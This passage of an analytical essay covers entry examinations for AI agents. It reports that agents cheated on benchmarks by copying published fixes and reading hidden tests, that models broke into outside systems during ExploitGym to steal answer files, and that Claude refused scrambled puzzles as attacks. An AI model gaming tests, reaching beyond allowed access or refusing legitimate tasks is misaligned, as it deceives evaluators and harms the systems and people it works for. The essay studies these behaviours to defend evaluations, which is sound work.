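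| Turn down a forbidden request | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Write a report on an order | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Say whether a refund is due (it isn't) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 1 |

Under the original marking, the constant reply passes with six items out of ten. The reference agent averages eight, and the operator wants it to beat the constant reply by at least three items, so ε is 0.3. The score is inadmissible because 0.6 + 0.3 is more than 0.8. Raising the pass mark to seven would keep out the constant reply, but it would still admit an agent that gives the constant reply and can also make one simple change to a record.

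The operator therefore revises the marking. An agent that refuses a request must now name the rule that forbids it, and the grader checks the figures in each report against the order. The yes-or-no question is unchanged. The constant reply now earns one point out of ten. The new marking is harder for the reference agent, which averages seven. The score is admissible because 0.1 + 0.3 is less than 0.7.

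The operator can then reconsider the pass mark. If the reference agent has a 70% chance of getting each item right, independently of the others, it passes about 85% of the time with a pass mark of six and about 95% of the time with a pass mark of five. The constant reply still falls four points short of a pass mark of five.

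## What happens when the same questions are used again?

An operator that fixes its marking can still pass agents that had the right answers in advance. Most of the evidence for this comes from benchmarks, because researchers can often read a full log of what each agent did, while the operator of an entry examination usually sees only the answers.

### Answers packed into the agent

Terminal-Bench tests agents on practical tasks done by typing commands into a computer. The tasks are public, and developers submit their agents' results to a leaderboard. Community members found that several agents had received improper help, and Terminal-Bench published the cases with some of the developers' explanations.

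The clearest case is OB-1, an agent from the company OpenBlock. Its program file contained encrypted solutions to the tasks, so it could look up answers instead of working them out. Terminal-Bench removed it from the leaderboard, and OpenBlock apologised publicly. OpenBlock had broken the rules before, by changing the time limits in an earlier submission. That time, it said it hadn't known this was cheating and resubmitted with the correct limits, and Terminal-Bench (2025) restored OB-1 to first place.

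QuantFlow's agent, Pilot, uploaded each task's folder of tests during setup, which gave it access to the grader's checks. QuantFlow said it had left this step in by accident when adapting its own testing code for the submission. Terminal-Bench removed Pilot and invited QuantFlow to resubmit. Another agent, ForgeCode, starts by writing itself a file of instructions, and several times it downloaded the solution from the internet and included it in that file. Terminal-Bench changed the scores for those attempts to zero. It reports no explanation from ForgeCode's developers.

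Terminal-Bench reserves "cheating" for submitters who alter the benchmark to their advantage or give their agent information about particular tasks. If the model finds a loophole by itself, Terminal-Bench calls this reward hacking and cancels only that attempt. The distinction seems fair to developers, but it matters less to an operator who wants to know what an agent can do. If QuantFlow's explanation is true, an honest mistake can inflate a score as much as deliberate cheating.

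Developers must now supply a log of every successful attempt, which an AI judge checks for reward hacking. Terminal-Bench runs some automatic checks for cheating by submitters but still relies on its community to spot cases afterwards. An exam like Kaggle's, which collects 16 short answers, gives a judge or a community very little to examine.

### Answers found during the test

An agent that can search the web may not need its own table of stored answers, because it may find them online. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) ran three search agents from the company Perplexity on three public question sets. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent's sources included a copy of it from Hugging Face, where people had uploaded the questions with their answers. This happened for about 3.4% of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very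 hard questions written by experts. The rate was about 1% for SimpleQA and between 2% and 4% for GPQA.

In one log, an agent worked out a wrong answer, then found the official answer and submitted that instead. To check that the contaminated questions weren't just easier, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and asked the same questions again. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. Since so few questions were affected, this would change a total score on Humanity's Last Exam by only about half a percentage point. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, possibly because their search tools couldn't read the previews there. The Perplexity agents, which nobody had told to cheat, found the answer key by searching for the question, as a search agent should.

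The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, looked for the same problem in its own records. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, explain that CAISI built an AI tool to search old logs for cheating, and people then checked the successful cases. Agents had solved tasks by finding answers online in at least 0.3% of the logs for Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real bugs in public software, they had looked up a later version of the code in at least 0.1% of the logs.

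The tool found only four such successes on Cybench, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. Separately, CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench answer left in a configuration file by mistake. Unsuccessful attempts to get around the tasks were much more common. Every model tried to guess at least one Cybench answer without solving the puzzle, but no guess was right.

Those logs date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models have cheated far more. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports an audit by Cursor, which makes AI coding software. An AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of bug-fixing tasks, without knowing which attempts had succeeded. In 57% of them, the model found the published fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In another 9%, it took the fix from the project's change history, which the test environment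 had included by mistake. Among the successful attempts, 63% had retrieved the fix.

Cursor then hid the history, blocked most of the internet and ran the test again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a percentage point. Cursor has an interest in the result because it sells a competing model and promotes its own private benchmark, but its model had the largest drop. Jain adds that the size of the gap depends on the prompt. For example, telling the model to keep working without stopping led to more attempts to cheat.

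The two results for Opus 4.8 also show why a copied answer doesn't prove that an agent is incompetent. If 63% of its successes were copied, it copied the fix on about 55 of every 100 tasks. Yet it solved only 14 fewer per 100 when it could no longer look fixes up. So it could probably have solved about three quarters of the copied tasks by itself, but an operator who sees only the answers can't tell which ones.

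### How often do agents pass without earning it?

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these audits. The audit covered 3,810 attempts that had received full marks, from five benchmarks and 29 combinations of model and benchmark. A simple program first flagged suspicious actions, such as reading the change history. An AI judge then decided whether the agent had earned the pass. A second AI judge argued the opposite case, and if the two disagreed, another model made the final decision.

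The judges treated a pass as earned unless they found evidence against it. To call it a violation, they needed to find a specific exploit, signs that the agent had chosen it knowingly, and a link to the grade. The table gives the share of tasks with at least one violation, among tasks that all the compared models from the same company had passed. (For the newest models the set is sometimes smaller, because they passed fewer tasks.)

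| Benchmark | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 73% | 11% | 68% | 0% |
| SWE Atlas (writing tests) | 10% | 2% | 4% | 0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 1% | 3% | 13% | 0% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 10% | 10% | 13% | 4% |
| MCP Atlas (using tools) | 0% | under 1% | not compared | 0% |

All five benchmarks reuse fixed tasks, but only SWE-bench Pro has very high violation rates. Its tasks come from bugs that were already fixed, and in many runs the fix was still in the change history. This accounts for most of GPT-5.6 Sol's violations across all the benchmarks. So reusing questions does the most damage when the agent can also find the answers.

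The violation rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen steeply before it fell. It was 2% for GPT-5.1 Codex and 24% for Opus 4.7, both older than the models in the table. Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each task and Fable 5 only one, so the rise between them was probably larger than the figures show. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the later fall to better model behavior, because they had not standardized access to the change history and the internet across runs. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the compared tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those 13.

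These rates depend on labels assigned by AI judges. Two of the researchers labelled 39 attempts by hand and agreed on 31 when classing passes as earned, unearned or violation. The AI judges matched all 31, but the attempts people agree on are likely to be the easy ones. The table also leaves out passes that were unearned but showed no clear evidence of cheating, which made up another 8 of Fable 5's 21 compared passes on Agents' Last Exam.

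### People who memorised the questions

Testing organisations had learned much of this from human candidates decades earlier. In 1994 Kaplan, a company that prepares students for exams, set out to show that candidates could memorise the computerised GRE. Motz (1997), the judge in the lawsuit that followed, describes the attempt in *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd*. Four Kaplan employees took the test in August, mainly to get a feel for it, according to their testimony. ETS, which ran the GRE, switched to a second question pool in October. Three more employees then took the test and reported many questions in common. Kaplan sent another fifteen, and its list grew to about 200 questions.

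Kaplan said this was 70% to 80% of the questions on the test, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994). Each employee had taken the test once, with instructions to remember as much as possible, and only eighteen of them had seen the second pool. By the harvesting formula, eighteen sittings of an exam that draws 16 questions from a pool of 200 would reveal 78% of the pool. Kaplan's employees therefore did about as well as a program in that example that copied every question it was shown.

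The president of ETS reportedly replied that Kaplan's questions were old. Two more employees took the test and confirmed that they weren't. ETS then stopped the test for a week, offered it on fewer days for much of 1995 and began to rotate its question pools. It also sued Kaplan for copying its questions. *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* (Viadero, 1998) reports that Kaplan paid $150,000 and promised not to memorise ETS questions again.

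Kaplan had a commercial motive for embarrassing ETS and admitted that it had no concrete evidence of widespread cheating by real candidates. Such evidence came later, in The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002), which reports that students in China, South Korea and Taiwan had posted memorised questions on websites over the previous academic year. An unknown number of them raised their verbal scores dramatically. ETS was still reusing questions and giving the test six days a week.

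### Separating memory from understanding

The GRE cases show that candidates could collect the questions, but not how much examiners can still learn from a high score when a candidate has seen them. A study of American pilots measured this directly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had published its test questions since the mid-1980s. The test for a private pilot's licence had 60 questions, drawn from a public bank of 915. Some trainees used flash cards with only a question number on one side and the letter of the correct answer on the other. Candidates took 73 minutes on average to finish the test, and the fastest finished in two minutes.

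A trainee could learn the material properly and then memorise the answers to save time, so speed alone doesn't prove ignorance. Casner, Jones and colleagues (2004), in *FAA Pilot Knowledge Tests*, therefore gave 48 trainees another test soon after the official one, mixing original FAA questions with altered versions. For questions about facts and concepts, the researchers shuffled the answer choices, reworded the text or wrote a new question about the same idea. For questions that required a skill, such as reading a chart or planning a flight, they kept the problem and changed the data.

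Shuffling and rewording made no difference to the scores. When skills questions used new data, the average score fell from 87.9% to 73.8%. On new questions about familiar concepts, the average fell from 87.5% to 64.6%, below the pass mark. The new questions might have been harder than the originals, although three flight instructors had agreed that they weren't. Some trainees may also have been unwilling to work through unfamiliar problems after a long exam.

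The trainees had learned more than the answer letters, but many could not apply what they had learned to a slightly different case. Changing the data also defends against a lookup table much better than rewording does. The FAA seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. In 2003 it began to shuffle the answer choices, but it also stopped publishing most of the skills questions. It released a few examples of each type and used different data in the real test.

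Even so, the trainees did far better on the altered questions than the 33% they would have got by guessing among three choices. Memorising had inflated their scores by 14 to 23 percentage points, but they still knew a good deal about flying.

### When a fixed pool is good enough

With a fixed pool, the operator pays once to write and check the questions, and each extra sitting costs almost nothing. Every candidate faces questions from the same source, so scores are easy to compare. After a few hundred sittings, the operator also knows how hard each question is and can remove those that strong agents get wrong because the wording is ambiguous.

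A short exam from a fixed pool can work well as a first filter if nobody has seen the questions. Suppose a strong agent gets 90% of the questions right and a weak one gets half. With 16 questions and a pass mark of 12, the strong agent passes 98% of the time and the weak one 4%. The operator can then run its more expensive tests only on the agents that pass.

An entry examination can keep filtering agents with reused questions only if the questions stay secret and each owner, not just each agent, gets few attempts. How long it remains effective depends on how well secrecy, rotation and limits on exposure work.

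### Keeping the questions and answers secret

When an operator stops publishing its questions, other people may reconstruct them. Wood (2011) reports in *Sharp rise in failures after changes to FAA Knowledge Test question banks* that the FAA had kept its knowledge test questions private for nearly seven years, but companies still sold study guides that closely matched them. The FAA then changed some of its question banks without warning, and unusually many applicants failed. A flight instructors' association asked the FAA to bring back the old questions and erase the failures. The association gave no overall figures, and the new questions may have been harder. But it complained that applicants had prepared for a test that "was not what they expected", which suggests that many had relied on the old questions.

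Secret answers can also be stolen. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into outside systems while taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, to look for information that would help them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the customer data they reached at Hugging Face consisted of stored solutions to ExploitGym and a related test. Operators should therefore expect that a capable candidate may try to steal the answer file.

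Even when a question is secret, its answer may be public. In one task in Agents' Last Exam, the agent must reconstruct the digital description of an industrial robot. Luo and colleagues found that three models had passed by downloading an existing description, each from a different place. The researchers cut off all outside network access, because blocking those addresses one by one would not have been enough. Each model then made three new attempts. Only one of the nine succeeded, which showed that the task was hard, but in that attempt the agent worked out the robot's structure from the supplied files, which showed that it was possible.

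Closing one route to the answer may leave another open. In a SWE-bench Pro task, Luo and colleagues blocked access to the fix in the change history and confirmed that the old exploit no longer worked. But a copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere on the machine, and an agent found it in one of seven new attempts. They therefore recommend retrying the old exploit after a repair and also having agents attempt the task afresh.

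CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes similar precautions. The centre now runs its coding tests fully offline. It suggests adding checks that the agent doesn't know about, and sharing solution files only on request or with protection against automated copying. An operator that doesn't host the agent itself can't run an examination offline, so it needs questions whose answers a search engine can't find.

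### Rotation and limits on exposure

About every six months, the organisers of Agents' Last Exam move some private tasks into the public set and retire some of the public ones. According to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, the official leaderboard uses held-back private tasks. Developers can practise on the public tasks, and outsiders can inspect them for faults, without seeing the tasks used for the leaderboard. This is a sensible design for a benchmark. The violations that Luo and colleagues counted were all on public tasks, so they are not evidence for or against it.

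Six months is a long time for an entry examination that is open every day. ETS began rotating its GRE pools in January 1995, but the website scandal still happened seven years later. FairTest's *GMAT Cheating Scandal Illustrates Computerized Testing Vulnerability* notes that test-makers said they had adopted much larger pools and changed them more often, but that there is no proof of this. FairTest is not neutral, since it campaigns against much standardised testing, but outsiders can rarely check such assurances. In May 1994, ETS told New York legislators that it used many pools at once, when it was using only one.

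Some operators instead limit how often each question appears. According to FairTest, an ETS test designer wrote that no such limit could stop an organised group of memorisers. ETS's president later conceded that in November 1994 "one or two good memorizers" could have substantially helped a later candidate, because different people's tests shared so many questions.

A strict limit on how often each question is shown reduces the damage but requires more new questions. Suppose 500 agents sit an examination each week, roughly the number that took Kaggle's in its first week, and each gets 16 random questions. If the operator retires each question after *E* showings, it needs 500 × 16 / *E* new questions a week. Suppose also that 5% of the sittings are by members of a group that immediately share every question and its correct answer. The probability that the group has not seen a question after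 *j* showings is 0.95ʲ. Averaging 1 − 0.95ʲ over the question's *E* showings, with *j* as the number of earlier showings, gives the share of questions for which a member already has the answer. The last column gives the chance that a member reaches the pass mark of 12 out of 16 if it gets half of the unfamiliar questions right.

| Showings before retirement | New questions per week | Share already known to the group | Chance that a weak member passes |
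|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 200 | 56% | 74% |
| 10 | 800 | 20% | 16% |
| 5 | 1,600 | 10% | 8% |

Without any shared answers, the weak agent would pass 4% of the time. An operator who replaced 200 questions every week would do a lot of work and still admit most of the group's weak agents. Limiting each question to ten showings is much safer, but it requires writing and checking 800 questions a week. Ten showings are also too few to measure a question's difficulty reliably, so the operator would lose both the light workload and the known difficulty that made a fixed pool attractive.

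## Do freshly generated questions defeat stored answers?

An operator that retires each question after ten showings may have to write hundreds a week. A program can write them for almost nothing and give every candidate questions that nobody has seen before. A table of harvested answers is then useless, because it doesn't contain the new questions. But if the same method solves all the new questions, a cheat only has to work it out once.

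### How an item generator works

A simple generator chooses a type of problem, picks the numbers or names (the parameters) at random, inserts them into a text template, and computes the correct answer, which stays on the operator's server. One template might be "A theatre sells *a* tickets at *b* dollars each. How much money does it take?" If *a* and *b* can each be any whole number from 1 to 1,000, this template produces a million different questions.

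By the harvesting formula, a cheat who sees 16 of them per sitting would need about 104,000 sittings to collect 81%. But anyone who has seen two or three can write a function that answers all of them:

*f*(*a*, *b*) = *a* × *b*

The generator uses this function to compute the correct answer. A cheat's program also has to find the two numbers in the text, which is easy if the wording never changes.

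The number of questions therefore overstates the difficulty. What matters is how many different methods of solution the generator demands. Suppose it has *m* equally common methods and picks one at random for each of 16 questions. After *n* sittings, a cheat can expect to have seen this share of the methods:

share of methods seen = 1 − (1 − 1/*m*)¹⁶ⁿ

With 20 methods, one sitting reveals 56% of them and three sittings reveal about 91%. With 200 methods, 20 sittings reveal 80%, almost the same as for a fixed pool of 200 questions. The generator still has an advantage because the cheat must write a working function for each method instead of saving an answer, but a coding agent can probably write most of these functions from a few examples.

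Some methods may also come up more often than others. If 4 of the 20 methods account for 80% of the questions, a program that knows only those four will get at least 12 out of 16 in about 80% of sittings. A useful measure of a generator is the fewest methods a program needs to know to reach the pass mark.

For some published tests this number must be small. *HATCHA*, from the software company monday.com, is a reverse CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to admit AI agents and keep people out. Its five built-in challenge types are arithmetic, reversing text, counting characters, sorting and decoding binary. A separate short function can solve each type, although operators can add their own.

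### Moltbook's lobster problems

*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) reports that Moltbook, a social platform for agents, began using generated questions in early February 2026. A few days earlier, two accounts that probably belonged to one person had flooded the site with spam, at one point posting about 5,000 times in a minute.

An agent that submits a post or comment on Moltbook now receives a short word problem, often about a lobster. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran 13 agents on the site for a week and gave them instructions for this test. Each problem requires the agent to add, subtract, multiply or divide two numbers. Random-looking capitals and stray symbols disguise the text. The agent has five minutes to give an answer to two decimal places. If it fails or runs out of time, its post stays invisible to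 others, and after ten failures Moltbook suspends the account.

In one example, with the disguise removed, a lobster's claw force is thirty-two newtons and increases by twelve, so the answer is 44.00. The disguise defeats a lookup table that relies on exact matches. If the generator can put a symbol after any of 60 letters, it can write this one problem in 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, ways. But a program that can decode the disguised text needs only four methods to solve every problem of this form.

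Programmers have published at least two solvers that use ordinary code and no language model. Clawofaron describes one in *Building a CAPTCHA Solver for Obfuscated Math*. It needed five bug fixes in a day and then solved all five problems in a small test set. The other is *moltbook-verify*, whose makers report a success rate of about 70% on more than 120 comments by five agents. Some of its failures came from badly garbled numbers, and others from unfamiliar wording, such as "shared among" for division. Unfamiliar wording is a better defence than new numbers, because the solver's author has to add a rule for each new phrase.

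A pass therefore doesn't show that a language model took part. 10a Labs notes that people can also pass, either by solving the problem by hand or by giving it to a language model.

The *moltbook-verify* developers think the test mainly stops agents that run on small models, which struggle with the garbled text. They built their solver to help such agents. Their claim is plausible, but they give no measurements to support it. If they are right, Moltbook turns away some real agents while admitting people and scripts.

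The suspension rule does more to limit spam. If failures add up over the life of an account, a program with a 70% success rate makes about 23 visible posts, on average, before its tenth failure. Repeating January's flood of 5,000 posts would use up more than 200 accounts. But a solver that was right 95% of the time would make about 190 posts per account and need only about 26 accounts, so the protection depends heavily on how accurate solvers become.

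### Browser Use's sign-up puzzle

Browser Use, a company whose software lets agents operate web browsers, tried a more varied puzzle generator. An agent that solved a puzzle received an API key without human help. Secilmis explains in *Prove You Are a Robot* that the generator chose a problem type, parameters and a language at random, spelled the numbers in that language, and then garbled the text.

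The published example uses Toki Pona, a very small invented language in which *luka* means five. Two trains start 100 miles apart and approach each other at a combined speed of 118 miles per hour. A bird flies back and forth between them at 116 miles per hour until they meet. To find how far the bird flies, one could add up an infinite series of shorter and shorter trips. But the trains meet after 100/118 of an hour, so the bird flies

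116 × 100 / 118 ≈ 98.31 miles

A program needs only the formula to solve this puzzle for any distance and speeds, even if a person seeing it for the first time may need a flash of insight. It would need a list of number words for each extra language and another formula for each extra problem type. A script should therefore be enough in principle, though it would take more work to write than a solver for Moltbook.

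Secilmis claimed that an agent could read the text easily while a person would give up. The company described a more modest aim on the programmers' forum Hacker News, where lukasec wrote in *Prove you are a robot* that the test was meant to let people's agents in and keep out scripts that collected API keys in bulk. lukasec added that it was fine if a few people got through with a model's help.

One commenter asked what would stop the owner of such a script from calling a language model a thousand times. The test could only make this more expensive, since the owner would have to pay for the calls. Another member of the team compared the puzzle to a proof of compute, which suggests they saw it partly as a fee. By August 2026, Browser Use had retired the puzzle and was telling most users to create an API key and give it to their agent. The announcement gives no reason.

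### BOTCHA, imrobot and agentproof

Operators who don't want to write a generator can install one. Three open-source packages show how much the makers' claims can differ from what a test requires.

imrobot generates a random string and a list of operations, such as reversing the string and then encoding it in a standard format. Pechnicki, in *Why I Built a Reverse-CAPTCHA That Verifies AI Agents, Not Humans*, says that it can verify that clients are "actual AI models", as opposed to scrapers or unauthorised bots. It can't. Every operation is a routine one for a computer, and the package includes a function that solves its own challenges, so a script of a few lines suffices. The project's website, imrobot's *I'm a robot*, comes closer to the truth when it says that "only programmatic agents" can solve them. The test keeps out people working by hand but very few programs.

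The default test in *BOTCHA* has two parts. In one, the client must compute five hashes within half a second. A hash is a short code that a fixed procedure calculates from a piece of data. A script can do this almost instantly, whereas a language model would normally have to run code to do it, so this part favours the script. The other part has three questions, such as logic puzzles and analogies. The makers say only language models can answer these, but they publish no test of that claim.

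Operators can also choose a version that uses only hashes, which any script can pass. BOTCHA supplies client software that solves challenges automatically, and the example code doesn't set up a language model, so at least one way of passing probably doesn't need one. An agent can also skip the challenge by paying a tenth of a cent per admission.

*agentproof* claims much less. In its example, the client receives scrambled instructions and a numbered list of words with colour tags. The client must keep the words tagged "amber", put them in order and join them in capitals, which gives "EMBER-HARBOR-SIGNAL". The challenge expires after two minutes. A script written for this template could probably solve it, and *agentproof* states that passing does not prove protection against every scripted solver. Passing also doesn't prove which model answered.

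The package can also run simple programs that contain no language model against its own challenges. Any operator with a generator should run a similar test, just as it should run a null agent through its examination. The operator can give a programmer or coding agent a few dozen sample questions and a day to write a solver. If the solver passes without a language model, the operator needs a different kind of question, perhaps one that requires real language understanding, as *aCAPTCHA* (2026) proposes.

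### What happens when researchers alter the questions?

Researchers also use generators to change the numbers or wording of well-known problems and see whether a model's score falls.

The best-known study of this kind is GSM-Symbolic, which researchers at Apple published in 2024. They made templates from 100 grade-school maths problems and varied the names and numbers. Adding a clause that seemed relevant but had no effect on the answer reduced accuracy by up to 65%, according to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026). Many people took such results as evidence that language models matched patterns instead of reasoning.

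The 2024 figures are a poor guide to current models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* applied seven kinds of change, at increasing strength, to the same 100 problems and found that stronger models largely coped with changes of format and wording. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both* (2026), another study based on GSM-Symbolic, the model did grade-school arithmetic reliably without running code. Solving the problems by writing code was the method least robust to new names and numbers, perhaps because code can't help if the model has misread the question.

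Some models still struggle with harder problems and stranger changes. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) used 13 methods to scramble problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. For example, they reversed the order of the words or mixed two problems together letter by letter. In nearly every case, they told the model how to undo the change. The table shows the average drop in accuracy.

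| Model | Average fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B (open-weight) | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% |
| Nemotron-7B (open-weight) | 53% |

Claude's score fell mainly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attack. Browser Use's puzzle seems to have caused a similar problem, since a commenter on Hacker News reported that Claude Code refused it as a violation of Anthropic's usage policy. An operator that garbles its questions to keep out scripts may therefore reject strong agents for reasons unrelated to their ability.

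This experiment provides little evidence about memorised answers, because the scrambling changed neither the numbers nor the answers. A model that had memorised a problem could unscramble the text, recognise the problem and give the right answer. As with the pilots' test, an examiner has to change the data, not just the wording, to make a stored answer wrong.

A drop in accuracy after a problem's numbers are changed is also hard to interpret. Golikov and colleagues point out that the model may understand the problem but make an arithmetic mistake with the new numbers. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) lists cases in which frontier models lost accuracy on olympiad-style problems altered with changes such as new names, irrelevant details and a different setting. These are selected examples, so they show that strong models can still fail this way but not how often.

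I think these results are mostly good news for entry examinations. A strong agent should have little trouble with new numbers in a familiar type of problem, while a lookup table has no answer. Generated questions therefore separate agents from lookup tables, but they separate agents from purpose-built scripts only when the questions are too varied for a script to handle.

### Are the new questions equally hard?

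Organisations that test people have also used generators, which they call automatic item generation. A specialist writes a template, which is a question with slots for the numbers or details, and a program fills the slots. They do this mainly to save money. An ordinary question is usually tried on a few hundred candidates to measure its difficulty before it is used. With a generator, the organisation can try some questions from a template and assume that the rest are equally hard.

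Changing the numbers in a puzzle can easily change its difficulty. In the train puzzle, a combined speed of 100 miles per hour makes the answer equal to the bird's speed, so the candidate hardly has to calculate, while a combined speed of 118 requires long division. For a language model, the numbers may matter less than the text around them, so a specialist's sense of what is easy may not help. *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (2025), which examines puzzles as a way to slow down agents that use websites, concludes that maths and logic puzzles are hard to generate automatically at varying levels of difficulty.

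When a generator's questions vary in difficulty, the result can depend on luck. Suppose an agent gets 90% of the easy questions right and 50% of the hard ones, and needs 12 out of 16 to pass.

| Easy questions | Hard questions | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 82% |
| 4 | 12 | 15% |

If easy and hard questions are equally common and the generator picks them at random, about 8% of sittings will have a draw this lopsided or worse. An operator can prevent this by giving every candidate the same number of easy and hard questions, but it first has to find out which questions are easy and which are hard. It could do this by testing several agents of different strengths on a large sample from each template. If the scores within a template vary widely, the operator should narrow the range of numbers or split the template in two.

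Candidates may also find the easy questions before the operator does. One Hacker News commenter had an agent keep asking Browser Use for new puzzles until one arrived with the numbers in Chinese characters, which the commenter could mostly read, and then solved it with a little help from the agent. If one puzzle in ten is easy for a candidate, asking for 20 puzzles gives that candidate an 88% chance of getting at least one easy one. An operator should therefore count an abandoned question as an attempt, or give the same candidate the same question again.

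### Answers that the generator gives away

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that agents taking ExploitGym in July 2026 worked out how the test generated its expected answers. An operator should make sure nobody can derive an answer from the generator without doing the work the question is meant to test.

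Freshly generated questions can still be predictable if their randomness is weak. Most programs produce "random" numbers by a fixed procedure from a starting value called a seed. A generator seeded with the time in whole seconds can produce only 86,400 different examinations a day, however many questions its templates allow. A candidate with a copy of the generator could prepare for all of them. The operator should take each seed from an unpredictable source and keep it off the candidate's machine. The generator's code can then be public, which lets outsiders look for faults. *aCAPTCHA* follows this principle.

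The templates are harder to fix, because a generator that computes its answer with a short formula already contains most of the program a cheat would need. One way around this is to choose the answer first and build the question around it. For an agent that will handle accounts, the generator could write 40 invoices with matching payments and then change one invoice amount at random. The generator can record which invoice it changed, but the candidate has to compare the documents to find it.

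A short script could do that too if every invoice had the same layout and every error were a wrong amount. So the generator should also vary the layout and include other kinds of error, such as duplicate payments, missing discounts and amounts in the wrong currency. Each variation makes the script harder to write. A script that handled all of them would do much of the job the marketplace wants done, so admitting it would be less of a mistake.

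## Can an interactive probe rule out stored answers?

An examination that generates a new question every time can still admit a script whose author has worked out the templates. An interactive probe runs over several rounds, so the operator can also vary the later ones.

### What later rounds can add

A test for support agents might use a simulated customer who gives an order number only when asked and changes the request halfway through. The agent has to keep track of what it has learned, because a reply that was right in round two may be wrong in round five. The operator can also set a time limit for each round, which leaves less time to get help than a single limit for the whole examination.

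Whether this defeats a lookup table depends on where the variation comes from. Suppose a test has 20 steps with ten possible actions at each, which allows 10²⁰ sequences of actions. If the test always starts in the same state and always responds the same way to the same actions, a cheat needs to store only one successful sequence, like a walkthrough for a video game, and repeat it every time.

Unpredictable choices by the operator do matter. Suppose the operator's program picks one of two events at random at each step, and the right action depends on everything that has happened so far. The table then needs a row for every possible history:

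2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2²⁰ ≈ 2.1 million rows

With 40 steps, the answer key needs about 2.2 trillion rows. Shieber's argument about memorised conversations relies on this kind of growth. But a long test can still have a short answer key. If the right action depends only on the latest event, 40 rows are enough for the 20-step test.

### The design of aCAPTCHA

A team at Nankai University in China proposed a three-round admission test, *aCAPTCHA*, in March 2026. The team sorts applicants by three abilities, written ⟨*x*, *r*, *s*⟩: action (*x*), such as sending web requests; general reasoning (*r*); and memory from one round to the next (*s*). Each variable is 1 if the applicant can use that ability within a time limit τ, and 0 otherwise.

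An agent has all three abilities, written ⟨1, 1, 1⟩. A person also has all three but is too slow to use them in time, and so counts as ⟨0, 0, 0⟩. A script is any program with some but not all of them. For example, an ordinary program can send requests and store data but can't reason.

The team counts a program that only forwards text to a language model as a script, because it can't act, but says it becomes an agent once somebody adds the ability to act. This test requires only two actions, fetching a question and sending back an answer, so a few lines of code wrapped around somebody else's model could qualify as an agent.

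In the first round, the examinee receives a dense technical report and a question, and has 15 seconds to return a short answer. In the published example, five enzymes have shown odd readings, and the examinee must name the one whose reading was still odd when the laboratory repeated the measurement (PFK1). An early conclusion in the report, later withdrawn, points to a different enzyme, so a program that takes the first plausible name will be wrong.

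If the answer is right, the examinee receives a second report, which refers to the first only indirectly, with phrases such as "the enzyme previously identified as anomalous". The third report refers back to both. A wrong or late answer ends the session.

The team offers a proof that the test is sound, meaning that an applicant lacking at least one of the three abilities passes with probability at most ε. The proof assumes that any such applicant solves a challenge in time with probability at most ε. Passing means solving a challenge in time, so the theorem restates its assumption, and an operator can't use it to find out how small ε is. A lookup table containing the right answers is also a counterexample to the assumption, because it can't reason but can answer every stored question within milliseconds.

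### What the trial measured

The team tried the test on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent received a plain description of the task and the server's address, with no special software. Over 20 sessions the team recorded 47 rounds, with a median time of 7.1 seconds.

No people took the test. The team instead estimated the least time a person would need for an average report of 682 tokens (about 510 words), using published figures for reading, reacting and typing:

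682/5 + 0.35 + 10/0.9 ≈ 148 seconds

It then simulated 500 human attempts, which took a median of about 250 seconds. These estimates assume that a person reads the whole report and types the answer. Someone who read the question first, searched the report for a key term and pasted in the answer would be faster, but 15 seconds would still be very tight. The team acknowledges that a trial with real people would be stronger evidence.

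The paper also gives a pass rate of 90%, or 18 of the 20 sessions, but this figure measures only speed. It is the share of sessions in which no recorded round took longer than 15 seconds. Some sessions ended early because the agent gave a wrong answer, and the 47 rounds put a limit on how many could have reached the end. If *b* sessions stopped in round two and *c* reached round three, then

20 + *b* + 2*c* = 47

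Since *b* and *c* can't add up to more than 20, *c* must be between 7 and 13. At most 13 of the 20 sessions (65%) can have passed, and fewer did if the agent failed any third rounds. The team describes the agent as completing the protocol reliably, which these numbers don't support. Newer models may do better. Some failures may also have been correct answers in an unexpected form, because the server compares text almost exactly.

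### 540 examinations from 180 answers

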